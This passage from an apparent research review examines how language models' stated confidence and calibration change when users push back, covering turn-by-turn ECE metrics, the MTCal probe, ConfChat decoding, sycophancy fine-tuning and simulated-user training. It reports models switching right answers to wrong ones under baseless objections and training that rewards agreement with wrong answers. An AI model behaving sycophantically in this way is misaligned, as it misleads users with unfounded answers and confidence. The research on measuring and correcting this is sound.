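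RLCR's guarantee applies to a model that has found the best confidence for every input. Training brings a model closer to this on inputs like those in its training data. The model was never rewarded on conversations in which a user calls its answer stupid, so its confidence there depends on what it learned from calmer questions. A change of subject is enough to make calibration worse. RLCR's ECE was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 on other tasks, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it doubled from mathematics to general reasoning. Deliberately optimized inputs can do more damage. In 2025 experiments on older models, they sharply lowered stated confidence, and common defences helped little.

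### Measuring calibration turn by turn

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how calibration changes during an argument. It defines ECE@T as the ECE of only the answers given at turn T. ECE@D pools the answers from all turns before binning them, so underconfidence at one turn can cancel overconfidence at another.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on factual questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. After each answer, the user sent a random message from a set of eight. Most expressed doubt without giving a reason, for example by insulting the answer or claiming that most people would disagree. One suggested another answer. Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

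The table shows TriviaQA results, in percentage points, before and after the first challenge. DCal and MTCal are probes that the researchers trained to predict whether an answer is right.

| Model | Stated, ECE@1 | Stated, ECE@2 | DCal, ECE@1 | DCal, ECE@2 | MTCal, ECE@1 | MTCal, ECE@2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 58.2 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
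| Gemma 2 9B | 26.4 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Stated confidence became less well calibrated in all three models after the challenge. On the other two question sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 5 to 17 points, except for Gemma on Natural Questions, where it was about 48 points before the challenge and 47 after. The calibration of answer likelihood followed the same pattern. For Llama on TriviaQA, the ECE of answer likelihood rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points, mainly because the model became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's answer likelihood rose after the challenge, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

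In Tran's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the ECE of stated confidence fell after the user objected. The model's stated confidence was very low from the start, which suggests that the two groups obtained quite different numbers from similar models. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a neutral follow-up, so some of the rise might have occurred even if the user had simply asked again. The later turns are harder to interpret because they include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer so far.

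### MTCal and ConfChat

MTCal is a small network that takes the model's activations as input. To train it, Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers at each turn into bins by likelihood and calculated the accuracy of each bin. The network learned to predict the accuracy of the bin an answer belonged to. If answers with a likelihood of around 90% were right 85% of the time at the first turn and 50% at the second, the network's targets for those answers would be 85% and 50%.

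DCal is the same network trained on bins that pool all the turns. Its training data also included answers from later turns, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 6.6 to 21.3 points for Llama after a challenge. The comparison suggests that including arguments in the training data isn't enough if the training objective averages over them.

In one example, the model gives Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rises from 65% to 69% and then 75% as the model repeats this answer through two objections, and falls to 44% when the model then switches to Henry of Grosmont. The objections contain no evidence, but the model's persistence may be evidence that its answer is right, if it tends to keep right answers longer than wrong ones.

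MTCal doesn't change what the model says, so a user who asks Llama how sure it is would still get the poorly calibrated number unless the developer replaced it with the probe's. Replacing it requires access to the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues showed that a probe trained on TriviaQA also works on the other two question sets. But training and testing used challenges from the same eight messages, so it is unclear how well the probe would work when the challenge comes from a claimed expert or includes a long argument.

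Better calibration also didn't always mean a better Brier score. For Gemma on SciQ, MTCal had an ECE of only 4 points, compared with 16 for stated confidence. But stated confidence had the better Brier score over all turns (0.107, compared with 0.122 for MTCal), so it must have separated right from wrong answers better in this case. MTCal's targets are group averages, which may make it worse at singling out unusual answers.

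Another of their results suggests a simpler remedy. When the researchers scored each reply using only the original question, without the argument, the ECE of Llama's answer likelihood stayed between 7 and 9.5 points over five turns. With the argument included, it was 26 points at the second turn. The argument seems to have inflated the likelihood of whatever the model said next. Stated confidence might therefore also improve if the model were asked to rate its latest answer in a fresh conversation, much like the private estimates borrowed from expert panels, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

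Their other method, ConfChat, does change the model's answers. At each step, it scores the model's five most likely next tokens, giving 40% weight to the model's probability and 60% to MTCal's confidence. After the first turn, ConfChat also scores the tokens that would be most likely if the model had seen only the original question, and adds the two scores for any token that appears in both lists. For example, if the original answer's token scores 0.7 without the argument and 0.5 with it, its total of 1.2 beats a new answer's token that scores 0.9 but appears only in the list made with the argument.

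ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and held accuracy fairly stable as the user kept objecting. It did better than a prompt warning the model about misleading users. But these users almost never offered good evidence, so a method that favours the original answer was bound to score well. The experiment doesn't show whether ConfChat would still let a model accept a valid correction. ConfChat is also slow because it scores five candidates for every token.

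### Side effects of other training

If rewarding agreement taught models to be sycophantic, it might also damage their calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. The training gave the model a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a small bonus for confident language. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare this model with the original and with a copy trained on correct trivia answers.

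Calibration hardly changed, despite the paper's title. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.7 points for the original model, 9.9 for the copy trained on trivia and 10.3 for the sycophantic one. The 0.6-point difference between the sycophantic model and the original could easily be chance (p = 0.38). After a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model's ECE was 4.2 points, lower than the original's 6.0.

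This is weak evidence that sycophancy training is harmless. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a difference of 2 or 3 points, and the model had resisted the planted answers before training, so two passes over the data may not have changed it much. Sahoo also measured confidence by token probabilities on neutral questions, but damage from training a model to agree would be more likely to appear in the confidence it states after a user has given an opinion.

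Training unrelated to facts can considerably change the confidence a model states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version learned reactions that expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or capable. The table compares versions trained on a negative belief with versions trained on the opposite belief. The researchers trained Llama three times with different random seeds.

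| Measure and beliefs compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence (1–9), incapable or capable | −2.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Stated confidence (1–9), worthless or worthy | −2.3 to −2.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Changed answers after pushback, incapable or capable | +11 to +47 points | 0 | 0 |
| Changed answers after pushback, worthless or worthy | +19 to +23 points | +1 point | +1 point |

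The incapable and capable versions answered about the same number of factual questions correctly. But on questions that both could answer, the incapable versions assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable versions did, so they are unlikely both to be well calibrated. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how a model has learned to talk about itself, which matters to developers who train chatbots to have a warm, modest or assertive character.

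Llama was easier to sway when it stated lower confidence, but Qwen and Gemma were not. Even in Llama, the size of the effect varied greatly between training runs. Wu and colleagues compared opposite beliefs with each other, so we can't tell from the table whether the negative belief made Llama easier to sway or the positive one made it harder. They did not measure calibration or how stated confidence changed after pushback.

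### Training with users who push back

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on standard question sets, as did the successors described here. We do not yet know whether their models stay calibrated when a user disagrees. Zhang and colleagues studied conversations with such disagreement, but they trained a probe and did not change the model's stated confidence.

RLCR's derivation also holds for conversations, where p is the chance that the answer is right given everything the model has read so far. A developer could have simulated users argue with the model and apply the same reward after every turn. In the earlier two-option example, a model is 80% sure of A and the user says B. If such users are right 90% of the time, the chance that A is right falls to 31%. Keeping A would then earn at most 0.09 on average, while switching to B and stating 69% would earn 0.48. If users are right 60% of the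 time, keeping A and stating 73% would earn 0.53, while switching would earn at most 0.07. The same reward therefore encourages a model to accept good corrections, resist bad ones and adjust its confidence. BASIL's fine-tuning methods, by contrast, train a model to update consistently, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy.

Choosing the simulated users is difficult. If they are right 60% of the time and real users are right 90% of the time, the trained model will keep A and state 73% confidence when its chance of being right is only 31%. If the simulated users are always wrong, the model may learn to ignore valid corrections and still score well on ECE@T. Training against pressure had this side effect on models' answers in experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Yang and Yeung. Yang and Yeung remedied it by stating how reliable each source was, but they didn't train stated confidence,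 and the error rates of real users are seldom known.

Without training new models, researchers could test whether calibration survives pressure, because Damani and colleagues have released theirs. They could challenge the RLCR and RLVR models with the same arguments, including some where the user is right, and use a neutral follow-up as a control. They should compare the calibration error after the challenge as well as how much it rises. The RLVR model already states close to 100% confidence for everything, so its error may rise less than RLCR's and still be much larger.
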